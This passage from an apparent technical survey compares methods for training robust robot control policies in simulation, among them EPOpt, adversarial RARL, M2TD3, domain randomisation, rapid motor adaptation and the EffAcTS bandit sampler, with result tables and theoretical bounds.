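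Rajeswaran and colleagues trained policies with different values of $\varepsilon$ on the source distribution given earlier, which varies mass, friction, damping and joint inertia. They then tested each policy on a grid of settings. The percentiles below are taken across that grid.

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
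| One central setting | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 3,121 | 706 | 1,461 | 1,635 | 3,251 | 3,395 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

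All of the improvement in the mean came from varying the settings. Training on the worst tenth lowered the mean by 5% compared with $\varepsilon = 1$ but more than doubled the 10th percentile. A hopper that stays up for the whole run scores roughly 2,500. The policy trained at $\varepsilon = 1$ scored below that in more than a quarter of the grid, and the one trained at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ did so in less than a tenth.

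With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, only 12 trajectories remained for each update, and both the mean and the 10th percentile were lower than with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The 5% loss in the mean was measured on a grid that gives unusual bodies more weight than $P$ does, so the loss could be larger or smaller under $P$ itself.

In a simpler experiment that varied only the torso mass, the EPOpt policy hopped with almost no loss of performance at nearly every mass from 3 to 9. On Half-Cheetah, EPOpt also produced a policy that worked throughout the source distribution, as shown by maps of the return across settings.

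The test with a parameter that had not varied in training is harder to interpret. The policy trained with mass fixed at 6, but with friction, damping and inertia varied, coped with a broad range of masses. Rajeswaran and colleagues compared it with a policy trained at a single setting with the same mass. Both had seen only one mass, so the first policy's extra tolerance must have come from the varied parameters, from the selection of bad runs, or from both. A third policy, trained at $\varepsilon = 1$ on the same varied settings, would have separated these explanations.

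### An independent test

Packer and colleagues tested EPOpt on six tasks with two underlying algorithms, PPO and A2C. A2C is another standard method, which trains a policy together with an estimate of future reward. The success rates below are for policies without memory, averaged over the tasks.

| Algorithm | Default setting | Within the trained range | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
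| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |

EPOpt with PPO nearly doubled Hopper's success rate within the trained range and also helped on Half-Cheetah and a pendulum task. It did worse than plain PPO on the other three tasks, where the policy chooses from a few discrete actions. EPOpt with A2C mostly failed to learn, and neither version worked well when the policy had a recurrent network, which gives it memory. Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms trained on varied settings generalised better overall than the specialised ones.

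Policies in the default column trained in a single setting, so their trajectories differed only by chance, and EPOpt selected trajectories purely for bad luck. With PPO, this did no harm on average.

The test included little worst-tenth training. Each policy trained on 15,000 trajectories in batches of 100, for 150 iterations. The first 100 iterations used $\varepsilon = 1$, which keeps every trajectory, and the last 50 used only the worst tenth of each batch, or 500 trajectories in total. The small number of updates may also help explain the failure with A2C, which normally updates after much shorter stretches of experience.

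### A learned opponent

EPOpt needs a list of parameters to vary. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argued in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can list every way a simulator may differ from reality. They represented the differences as forces instead. Higher friction, for example, acts like an extra force at the contact points, opposing the motion.

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a second policy observes the robot's state and applies forces at chosen points on its body. On Hopper it pushes the foot, and on Half-Cheetah the torso and both feet. Its reward is the negative of the robot's reward, so it learns to apply the forces that most reduce the robot's reward.

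Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Freeze the opponent and update the robot's policy for several iterations, with a new batch of trajectories each time.
2. Freeze the robot's policy and update the opponent in the same way.
3. Repeat until neither side changes much.

The opponent has to keep learning, because the robot's policy could otherwise become specialised against one fixed pattern of pushes.

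RARL approximates training on the worst subset by using an opponent trained to produce bad trajectories. EPOpt samples a random batch and discards all but the worst trajectories, whereas RARL can train on every trajectory it simulates. However, training the opponent also takes simulation, using half the budget if both sides take equal turns.

The limit on the opponent's force takes the place of $\varepsilon$. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and a higher limit shifts the returns towards lower percentiles. But Pinto and colleagues give no formula relating the two, so an engineer cannot look up the force limit that corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

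The forces also differ from any fixed change in the robot's mass and friction. On Hopper, the trained opponent pushed the foot sideways in mid-air, then countered gravity and reduced friction when the foot was on the ground. This is closer to the rectangular opponent in robust planning, which can make a robot heavy at the gap and light on the bridge.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with plain TRPO. Even in tests without disturbances, RARL had a higher average return on Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker2D (a planar two-legged robot) and a swimming robot. The advantage was smaller and less consistent between the best policies from each method. RARL's best policy scored higher on Half-Cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2D (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614). Part of RARL's higher average therefore came from fewer failed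 training runs.

RARL and plain TRPO both trained at the standard mass and friction. When these values changed at test time, RARL policies kept more of their return, and they did better in most combinations of changed mass and friction. This is good evidence that training against adversarial forces gives some protection against different physics. The results don't show whether this works better than varying mass and friction directly during training, because RARL was compared only with plain TRPO.

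Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces from RARL's opponent make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong opponent can always prevent the robot from doing its task. The robot's policy then receives no useful signal. EPOpt has a similar problem when it starts with a small $\varepsilon$.

### An opponent that looks for crashes

A RARL opponent lowers the expected return, which may not lead it to rare disasters. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this in a driving simulator called TORCS. They trained ten estimates of each action's value, $Q^1, \dots, Q^{10}$, and treated the variance between the estimates as a measure of risk. Each side selects actions by a modified value:

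$$\hat{Q}_{\text{driver}} = Q_{\text{driver}} - \lambda \operatorname{Var}_k\left[Q^k_{\text{driver}}\right], \qquad \hat{Q}_{\text{opponent}} = Q_{\text{opponent}} + \lambda \operatorname{Var}_k\left[Q^k_{\text{opponent}}\right],$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. The driver avoids actions on which the estimates disagree, and the opponent prefers them. The reward also includes a penalty of 2.5 whenever the car is damaged or stuck, much larger than the reward for normal progress.

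The driver and the opponent take turns with full control of the car, the driver for ten steps and the opponent for one. When Pan and colleagues introduced the opponent at the start of training, the driver earned no reward, so they left the opponent out for the first 550,000 steps.

The table gives the average penalty per episode, where values closer to zero are better. The ensemble methods use the ten estimates.

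| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value learning | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, opponent | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, opponent, risk terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training with random disturbances gave little protection against deliberate ones. A crash usually takes several bad actions in the same direction, and random actions rarely share a direction. Adding the risk terms then cut the penalty against a trained opponent from 1.0 to 0.1.

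These results come from one race track, and the penalties average each method's best results, so they don't show its typical performance. The test against a trained opponent also favours drivers that had practised against one. The variance between estimates measures how much they disagree, which can shrink with more data even if the action stays dangerous. Because the test disturbances were actions, not changes to the car, the experiment gives little evidence of robustness to a different mass or friction.

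### Searching for the worst parameters directly

In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) returned to physical parameters that stay fixed during a run. Their algorithm, M2TD3, trains a policy to maximize its return in the worst setting within a given range. It builds on TD3, a standard algorithm that stores past transitions and reuses them many times.

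The central idea is to give the parameter setting to the critic, the network that estimates returns, so that its estimate $Q(s, a, p)$ depends on the setting $p$ as well as the state $s$ and action $a$. The algorithm can then calculate how the estimated return would change with, for example, slightly higher friction, without simulating that friction. At each update, it changes the policy to increase the estimate and moves the candidate worst setting to decrease it.

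A single candidate could get stuck in one bad region while the policy fails in another, so M2TD3 keeps five candidates. It trains the policy against whichever has the lowest estimated return, and replaces any candidate that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. On a pendulum task with uncertain pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

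The critic still needs data from the whole range of settings, or its estimates will be wrong where the policy has little experience. M2TD3 therefore draws settings uniformly for the first 100,000 steps, then samples around the candidates, widely at first and more narrowly later.

Tanabe and colleagues also explain why RARL's alternating training can fail. Let the policy choose $x$ to maximise $y^2 - x^2 + \alpha xy$, while the opponent chooses $y$ to minimise it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If each side fully optimises in turn, the policy chooses $x = \alpha y/2$ and the opponent replies with $y = -\alpha x/2$. For $\alpha = 3$ and a start at $y = 1$, this gives $x = 1.5$, $y = -2.25$, $x = -3.375$ and $y \approx 5.06$, so the values move further from the solution each time. If both sides instead take gradient steps simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, the distance to the solution shrinks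 by about 15% per step.

Stopping each side before it has fully optimised reduces the problem. But RARL's value estimate does not include the opponent's choice, so each side still learns in an environment that keeps changing.

The experiments covered 19 tasks with one to three uncertain parameters. Tanabe and colleagues tested each policy at ten values per parameter, averaged 30 runs in each setting, and took the lowest average as the worst case. The comparison with uniform sampling used the same TD3 algorithm. The table shows five of the tasks. Ant is a four-legged robot.

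| Task and varied parameters | Worst case: M2TD3 | Worst case: uniform | Mean: M2TD3 | Mean: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, torso and leg mass | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Walker, friction and torso mass | 3,140 | 2,310 | 4,720 | 4,540 |
| Half-Cheetah, friction 0.1 to 4.0 | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| Hopper, friction 0.1 to 3.0 | 621 | 528 | 2,680 | 2,570 |
| Hopper, friction 0.1 to 2.0 | 2,880 | 3,420 | 2,960 | 3,440 |

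Across all 19 tasks, M2TD3 had the better worst case in 13, and uniform sampling had the better mean in 13.

RARL did badly in the same experiments, with a worst-case return of −1,240 on the Ant task with uncertain torso mass. This version of RARL chose physical parameters instead of forces and used DDPG, a weaker predecessor of TD3. M2TD3's search method reached 1,280 with DDPG and 3,840 with TD3. The learning algorithm therefore explains only part of RARL's deficit, since RARL scored 2,520 lower even when both methods used DDPG.

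M2TD3 also needed relatively little simulation. It trained for 2 million steps on tasks with one uncertain parameter, equivalent to 2,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps, whereas EPOpt's main hopper results took up to 48,000 trajectories of at most 1,000 steps each. The comparison is rough because the tasks are not identical, but M2TD3's reuse of stored transitions probably accounts for much of the difference.

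### Are these policies too cautious?

Critics say robust training lowers performance in many settings to avoid failure in a few. Packer and colleagues cite this risk as a reason for interest in policies that adapt to their environment. In the Half-Cheetah task above, M2TD3's mean was about a third lower than that of uniform sampling, with no gain in the worst case. On Ant, the mean fell by 880 but the worst case improved by 2,490, which may be worthwhile if a fall would break the robot.

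Some of the caution comes from training against an opponent stronger than the problem requires. Tanabe and colleagues also tested a version of M3DDPG, a method for games between several agents, that assumes the worst parameters anew at every step. In most tasks, it did worse than their own search method did with the same learning algorithm. They attribute this to M3DDPG guarding against changes that cannot happen when the parameters are fixed.

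One response is to soften the objective with a larger $\varepsilon$. On EPOpt's hopper, increasing it from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the mean by only 58 points and lowered the 10th percentile by 1,213. Tanabe and colleagues softened the objective differently in SoftM2TD3, which trains against all five candidates and weights each by how often it has been the worst. Its mean was higher than M2TD3's in all six Ant and Half-Cheetah tasks, but in only 9 of the full set of 19.

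Another response is to limit the force the opponent can apply, the number of steps it controls or the range of parameters it can choose from. The range can matter more than the algorithm. When the upper limit on Hopper's friction fell from 3.0 to 2.0, the worst-case return rose by more than 2,000 under both M2TD3 and uniform sampling. Much of that rise reflects an easier test, which gives no guarantee for a robot on a surface with friction 2.5.

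On the narrower Hopper range, uniform sampling produced a policy with both a higher mean and a higher worst case than M2TD3's. Caution therefore cannot explain the result, because M2TD3 missed a better solution to the worst-case problem it was designed to solve. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimising a worst case is less stable than optimising a mean, and later studies report further cases where worst-subset training loses to uniform sampling. On this task, the uniformly trained policy's worst case was also within 20 points of its mean, so searching for hard settings had almost no room to improve it. M2TD3 also failed to raise the worst case on Half-Cheetah, where the gap was 2,740 points, so a large gap does not guarantee a gain.

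## Randomising the simulator widely, with and without memory (2017–2026)

Domain randomisation maximises the mean return over a broad source distribution of settings, rather than searching for bad ones. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, describe it as the dominant way to transfer policies from simulation to real robots. They add that how to choose the distribution remains poorly understood.

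### From random textures to random physics

An early success came in computer vision. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude simulated images with known object positions. They randomised the textures, lighting, camera position and distracting objects in each image. They hoped that with enough variety in training, the real world would look to the network like one more variation.

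The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot using its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Leaving distracting objects out of training raised the error in cluttered scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, but leaving out image noise made almost no difference.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied the idea to the simulator's physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a random target. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, the damping of each joint and the puck's friction. Segment masses ranged from 0.25 to 4 times their default values, and joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times. The delay between actions and the sensor noise also varied from step to step.

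They compared policies without memory to one that used an LSTM, a network layer that keeps a running memory of past states and actions. None of the policies was trained on the real arm.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, randomised | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Last 8 states and actions as input, randomised | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Memoryless, randomised | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
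| Memoryless, no randomisation | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

Randomisation clearly helps, even with so few trials, but the benefit of memory on the real arm is less certain. The LSTM succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the memoryless policy in 8 of 12. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in the LSTM's favour would still occur about one time in ten.

Peng and colleagues then retrained the LSTM policy with one source of variation removed at a time. The success rate on the real arm fell to 0.64 with fixed segment masses, 0.48 with fixed puck friction, 0.29 with a fixed delay between actions and 0.25 without sensor noise. Varying the action delay and adding sensor noise therefore mattered more than varying the masses or friction.

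### What memory buys

A small example shows why memory can help. A robot makes ten pushes per trajectory on a table that is either slippery or rough, with equal probability. A soft push scores 10 on the slippery table and 0 on the rough one, while a hard push scores 0 on the slippery table and 10 on the rough one. A medium push scores 6 on both. The policy cannot observe whether the table is slippery or rough.

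- A policy trained only on the slippery table always pushes softly. It scores 100 there and 0 on the rough table.
- The best memoryless policy for the mean always uses the medium push, and scores 60 on both tables.
- A policy with memory can start with a medium push, observe how far the puck slides, and then use the right push nine times. It scores 96 on both tables.

A policy given the table's properties from the start would score 100. Relative to that policy, the memoryless policy loses 4 points on every push, while a policy with memory loses 4 points in total, however long the trajectory.

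Memory can also reduce the conflict between the mean and the worst case. Suppose nine tables in ten are slippery. The memoryless policy with the best mean now always pushes softly, and scores 0 on every rough table. The best policy with memory starts softly and pushes harder if the puck does not move, which scores 100 on slippery tables and 90 on rough ones. Training on the worst settings then helps much less. This depends on the first push being harmless. If a wrong push sent the puck off the table, the policy would learn which kind of table it was on too late to adjust.

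### Identifying the parameters explicitly

An LSTM has to learn both to infer the physics and to act on it, using only rewards. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, split the problem between two networks. A universal policy takes the state and the parameter setting as inputs, and an identifier estimates the setting from recent motion. Training has four steps:

1. Train the universal policy across random settings, giving it the true parameters.
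2. Run it in new random settings, still with the true parameters, and record short histories of states and actions.
3. Train the identifier to predict the parameters from these histories.
4. Run the policy with the identifier's estimates in place of the true parameters, label the new histories with the true values, and retrain the identifier. Repeat this step a few times.

Step 4 is necessary because the histories from step 2 come only from a policy that knows the physics. A wrong estimate leads to unfamiliar motion, which makes the next estimate worse. Without step 4, the combined system did much worse than the policy given the true parameters. Three to five rounds of training closed most of the gap.

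The identifier needed little data. Each round used 30 settings and 5 seconds of motion per setting, so five rounds took 12.5 minutes of simulated motion. By comparison, the universal policy for a simulated hopper used 500 updates of 75,000 samples each.

On a cart-pole task, where the robot swings up and balances a pole, the policy did better with estimated parameters than with the true ones when pole length and mass were far outside the training range. Yu and colleagues suggest that the identifier learned to switch between behaviours the policy had already learned. They tested only in simulation, with at most four unknown parameters.

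### Rapid motor adaptation

Identifying many parameters exactly is difficult and often unnecessary. For example, a heavier body and weaker motors may affect a robot's motion in nearly the same way. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, therefore estimate only a summary of the parameters. They trained their method on a simulated four-legged robot and then used it on a real one.

1. In simulation, an encoder compresses 17 quantities, including friction, payload, motor strengths and local terrain height, into 8 numbers. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the walking policy together, so the 8 numbers come to describe how the robot should change its behaviour.
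2. An adaptation module learns to predict these 8 numbers from the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of motion. As with Yu and colleagues' identifier, it trains on motion produced with its own imperfect predictions.
3. On the real robot, the module updates its prediction 10 times a second, and the policy chooses actions 100 times a second. Neither network trains any further.

The simulated tests used somewhat wider ranges than training and redrew the parameters about once a second on average.

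| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| True parameters available | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Randomised policy with no parameter input | 62.4% |
| Explicit estimates of all parameters | 56.5% |
| Rapid motor adaptation with the module off | 52.1% |

Adaptation closed most of the gap between the ordinary randomised policy and the policy given the true parameters. Explicitly identifying the parameters did worse than ignoring them. The parameters changed frequently, which favours methods that adapt quickly, so the differences could be smaller when mass or friction stays fixed.

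The real robot weighed 12 kg and could carry another 12 kg with a high success rate. With the adaptation module off, it mostly stayed upright but did not move forward. In outdoor tests, it succeeded in all trials on sand, mud and dirt, and in 70% of trials down a flight of steps, although it had not trained on stairs.

The policy has trained only with exact summaries, but the adaptation module's predictions are never perfect. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds a training stage in which the policy learns to work with the module's estimates. The resulting controller let Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot, walk on foam, slippery surfaces and rough ground without further training on the real machine.

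### When randomisation provably works

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove bounds on the gap between the best return attainable in the target environment and the return that a policy trained with domain randomisation gets there. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) defines the gap in the same way.

The bounds rest on four assumptions. The simulator can reproduce the target exactly at one of its settings. Training finds the policy with the best mean return among all policies with memory. The settings are equally likely. And in every setting, the robot can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, if it chooses its actions well. For trajectories of $H$ steps and $M$ possible settings, the gap is then at most of order

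$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

Ignoring the logarithmic factor, a trajectory four times as long doubles the total loss and halves the loss per step. If every pair of settings differs clearly in the outcome of at least one action, the gap grows only as a power of $\log H$, because the policy can identify the setting early, as in the table example. Without such a difference, growth with $\sqrt{H}$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

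Suppose some policy with memory loses at most $C$ in every setting. Its average loss is then at most $C$. The randomised policy has the best possible mean return, so its average loss is also at most $C$. With $M$ equally likely settings, its losses add up to at most $MC$, and since none of them is negative, none can exceed $MC$. The factor $M$ reflects the weakness of the mean as an objective, since the argument doesn't rule out a policy that has zero loss in every setting but one and its entire loss there.

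For continuous parameters, the bound divides by the probability of drawing a setting close to the target, so widening the ranges loosens it. If "close" means that each of ten independent parameters falls in the right fifth of its range, the probability is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, and the bound is too loose to be useful. The success of the robot arm with 95 random parameters therefore needs another explanation, perhaps that most of these parameters had little effect on the task.

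The assumption about $D$ also excludes many robots. A hopper that has fallen cannot get up, so it is not safe to try out actions to identify its mass. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate.

### Linear systems and limited real data

Fujinami and colleagues study a simpler class of problems, with a more realistic source of uncertainty. The state follows

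$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the control input and $w_t$ random noise, and the cost is quadratic in the state and the input. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown. The engineer estimates them from $N$ real trials with random inputs, then designs a controller in one of three ways:

- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact.
- Robust control considers all systems compatible with the data at a chosen confidence level, and minimises the largest loss relative to each system's best controller.
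- Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over the same set of systems.

With enough trials, the excess costs of certainty equivalence, domain randomisation and robust control all fall as $1/N$, but with different constants. These depend on $F$, the information one trial gives about the parameters, and $G$, the sensitivity of the cost to errors in them. Certainty equivalence and domain randomisation have an excess cost of order $\operatorname{tr}(GF^{-1})/N$, which is the best possible rate. The bound for robust control is $d\,\lVert GF^{-1}\rVert/N$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For example, suppose that one of ten parameters contributes 10 to the excess cost and the other nine contribute 0.1 each. The trace is the sum of these contributions, 10.9, while the robust bound is ten times the largest, 100. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the difference is real, but they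 have no matching lower bound for robust control.

Caution is more useful when there is little data. In their example, a system has one state, with $A = 1.05$ and $B = 1$, but $A$ is estimated as 1.01. Certainty equivalence gives $u_t = -0.0424\,x_t$, so the true state is multiplied by 1.0076 at every step and grows without limit. A controller designed for the largest plausible $A$ avoids this growth.

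Domain randomisation should help too, because a controller that leaves a positive share of the sampled systems unstable has an infinite average cost. In simulations of a three-state system, domain randomisation and robust control both achieved stability with fewer trials than certainty equivalence. However, the proof for domain randomisation does not show this advantage, and it requires more trials than the proof for certainty equivalence.

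The infinite cost also limits what the result implies for reinforcement learning, because it makes the mean almost as strict as a worst-case objective. A fall by the hopper lowers the return by only a few thousand points, so a policy can maximise the mean and still fall in a rare setting. The theory also assumes a fully observed linear system that lies inside the sampled set.

A companion paper, *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025), proves that policy gradient finds the best controller for a finite sample of systems if the systems are similar enough. With three states, the formula allows their matrices to differ by at most about five parts in a billion. This condition is sufficient for the proof but may not be necessary in practice.

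### Ranges and failures on walking robots

Kumar and colleagues set their ranges by hand:

| Parameter | Training range | Test range |
|---|---|---|
| Ground friction | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 |
| Payload | 0 to 6 kg | 0 to 7 kg |
| Motor strength, relative to normal | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.22 |
| Position gain of the motor controller | 50 to 60 | 45 to 65 |

Some researchers started training with mild variation in mass, friction and motor strength and increased it steadily. Later methods widen the ranges automatically as the policy improves, or fit them to data from the real robot.

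The robot had no camera, and it sometimes fell after a sudden drop on stairs or when rocks blocked several of its legs. The Cassie controller was also blind. Randomising masses and frictions, however widely, does not let a blind robot detect a step ahead.

Wider randomisation ranges also do not close the gap caused by flexible joints. Two 2026 studies tested walking robots with added springs. The study on humanoids disturbs the joint torques during training, and the study on legged robots adapts the simulator to recorded motion.

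### When optimism works better

Randomisation can also help a robot that plans as it moves. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (Esteban, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block to a target position. At each step, the controller generates 128 random action sequences covering the next half second and simulates each one in several models with different friction, mass, motor gain and contact stiffness. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

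Esteban and colleagues scored each sequence by its average, highest or lowest cost across the models. Over 20 trials, scoring by the highest cost generally did worst, and it got worse with more models. Scoring by the lowest cost was best or close to best, particularly with about 16 models.

They illustrate a possible reason with two sequences. One has costs of 1, 8 and 9 in three models, and the other has a cost of 4 in all three. The second sequence has the lower average and the lower maximum cost, but only the first achieves good contact with the block in any model. Most random sequences never push the block usefully, so a rare success helps guide the planner's search. The robot can then correct its course at the next step. EPOpt's instability when it starts with a small $\varepsilon$ may have a similar cause.

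The study tests one planning algorithm on one task, without a real robot. It leaves open whether optimism would help in training policies, which cannot correct their mistakes by replanning.

### Does cheap simulation make careful sampling unnecessary?

Peng and colleagues trained for about 100 million simulated steps, which took 8 hours on 100 processor cores. Four years later, Kumar and colleagues trained their walking policy for 1.2 billion steps in about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor. That is about 50 million steps an hour, four times the earlier rate on far less hardware, although the robots and simulators differ. At this speed, the 48,000 trajectories of EPOpt's longest hopper runs would take less than an hour. Newer simulators run thousands of trajectories in parallel on a graphics processor.

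At such speeds, a sampler that halves the number of simulated trajectories may save only minutes, and the sampler itself takes time to run. An engineer can often discard most of the trajectories, as EPOpt does, and still train quickly. But uniform sampling still optimises the mean return, however many trajectories it uses.

Careful sampling remains useful when rare combinations of conditions matter. If three independent conditions each occur in 1% of draws, they occur together about once in a million trajectories. Kumar and colleagues' 1.2 billion steps amount to at least 1.2 million trajectories, so uniform sampling might produce such a combination only once or twice. Careful sampling also helps when simulation is slow, and detailed models of soft ground or flexible parts may run much more slowly than rigid-body physics.

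A controller that plans during operation must make each decision within a strict time limit. For every decision, the Push-T controller simulates 128 action sequences in each of its models, which takes 2,048 short simulations with 16 models and 8,192 with 64. A faster simulator shortens this planning but does not make real trials less expensive.

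## Choosing which settings to simulate with bandits and discriminators (2018–2020)

EPOpt discards 216 of its 240 trajectories in every iteration, although each one is evidence about where the policy is weak. If the hopper falls at torso masses of 8.7 and 8.9, it will probably fall at 8.8 too. Several groups used such patterns for active sampling, which means choosing the next settings based on earlier trajectories.

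### Predicting the worst tenth

Narayanaswami and colleagues start from the observation that a policy's return depends on the parameter setting, so a model can learn the relationship from a few trajectories. Their framework is EffAcTS, short for Efficient Active Trajectory Sampling. In the version they tested, one iteration has five steps:

1. A linear bandit picks a setting, and the simulator runs the current policy there once.
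2. The bandit updates its model and picks again, for $N_B$ trajectories in total. Low returns give high payoffs, so its choices move towards settings where the policy does badly.
3. The algorithm draws $N$ settings from the source distribution and predicts the return in each, without simulating any of them.
4. It runs the policy once in each of the $\varepsilon N$ settings with the lowest predictions.
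5. An ordinary policy gradient algorithm updates the policy on the trajectories from step 4 alone.

The bandit's model is a polynomial in the parameters, with features such as $1$, $m$ and $m^2$, where $m$ is the torso mass.

An invented example with a polynomial of degree 2 shows how few trajectories this can take. Suppose single runs at masses 3, 6 and 9 return 1,000, 3,000 and 2,000. Writing $x = (m-6)/3$, the curve through these points is

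$$\hat{\eta}(x) = 3{,}000 + 500x - 1{,}500x^2.$$

The curve predicts 2,000 at mass 4 and about 2,670 at mass 8, so the algorithm ranks mass 4 as harder without having simulated either. Evaluating the curve at 240 masses takes almost no time. But it would miss a narrow range of masses around 7.5 where the hopper falls, because no trajectory came from that range and a smooth curve would not dip there without data.

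A Gaussian process could represent such a dip if a trajectory landed in it. Narayanaswami and colleagues chose the linear bandit because it needs less computation, is simpler to implement and quickly concentrates on low returns. Its model may be poor where the policy does well, but this does little harm if it ranks the lowest-return settings correctly.

EffAcTS is also less prone than EPOpt to selecting unlucky runs from easy settings, because it picks the settings before running the training trajectories. A lucky run in a hard setting therefore stays in the batch, and the update can reinforce the behavior that worked.

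This selection also simplifies the gradient. If the predictions are perfect, the gradient of CVaR over settings is the average gradient over the selected settings. The cut-off shifts as the policy changes, but this has no first-order effect, because a setting that crosses the cut-off has a return equal to it and the total probability below it stays at $\varepsilon$. Unlike for CVaR over trajectories, any constant baseline works.

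### The cost of one iteration

EPOpt simulates $N$ trajectories per iteration. EffAcTS simulates $N_B$ to fit the bandit's model and $\varepsilon N$ to train the policy, so the ratio of their costs is

$$\frac{N_B + \varepsilon N}{N} = \frac{N_B}{N} + \varepsilon.$$

With $N = 240$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $N_B = 24$, this ratio is $(24 + 24)/240 = 0.2$, an 80% reduction. EffAcTS needs fewer simulations whenever $N_B$ is below $(1-\varepsilon)N$, which is 216 in this case. The ratio cannot fall below $\varepsilon$, so the possible reduction is largest when the objective concentrates on a small fraction of settings, and is at most half when $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

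The formula counts trajectories, but the saving in time can be much smaller. Narayanaswami and colleagues point out that the bandit has to run sequentially, since each choice depends on the last result. Rajeswaran and colleagues ran EPOpt's trajectories in parallel on six processors, so 240 trajectories of equal length take 40 rounds. EffAcTS with $N_B = 24$ would need 24 rounds for the bandit and 4 for training, or 28 in total. On a simulator that runs 240 trajectories at once, EPOpt needs 1 round and EffAcTS needs 25. The method therefore suits simulators that are slow or hard to run in parallel.

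### Results on Hopper and Half-Cheetah

Narayanaswami and colleagues tested EffAcTS on both robots, varying one parameter in some experiments and two in others. They used 30 to 60 trajectories per iteration, 75% to 87.5% fewer than EPOpt's 240, and report that the policies were still robust. However, one Hopper run left a region of settings where the policy was unstable.

They also measured how well the bandit found the worst tenth of settings. Across their tests, the median percentile of the selection ranged from 11.6 to 14.9, against a target of 10. Choosing settings at random would do far worse. But the bandit sometimes selected outliers as high as the 98th percentile, where the policy was doing better than almost anywhere else. The slightly high median probably does little damage, since it acts like a slightly larger $\varepsilon$. The outliers are more harmful because each one wastes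 a training trajectory, and repeated mistakes of this kind leave a weak region untrained.

The claimed saving is uncertain because Narayanaswami and colleagues compared their policies with the published EPOpt figures but trained their own with a different advantage estimator. The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state, and a better estimate makes the gradient less noisy. Some of the saving could come from the estimator. A cleaner test would run EPOpt, uniform sampling and EffAcTS with the same estimator and the same 30 or 60 trajectories. EPOpt might do badly with so few trajectories, since it would keep only three to six per update, but uniform sampling would use all of them.

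The experiments also used few runs, five each when one parameter varied and only one each when two did. Training the same algorithm twice on Hopper can produce quite different policies, so a single run is not enough to tell whether the unstable region is typical.

A small budget must also be split between fitting the bandit and training the policy. If an update used 24 trajectories, as in EPOpt, a budget of 30 would leave six for fitting the bandit's five coefficients to noisy returns. The framework allows the bandit to reuse data from earlier iterations, but those trajectories came from older versions of the policy.

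The polynomial becomes the main obstacle when more parameters vary, because a full degree-4 polynomial in $d$ parameters has $\binom{d+4}{4}$ coefficients. The last column assumes that the bandit needs at least one trajectory per coefficient and that the update uses 24 more.

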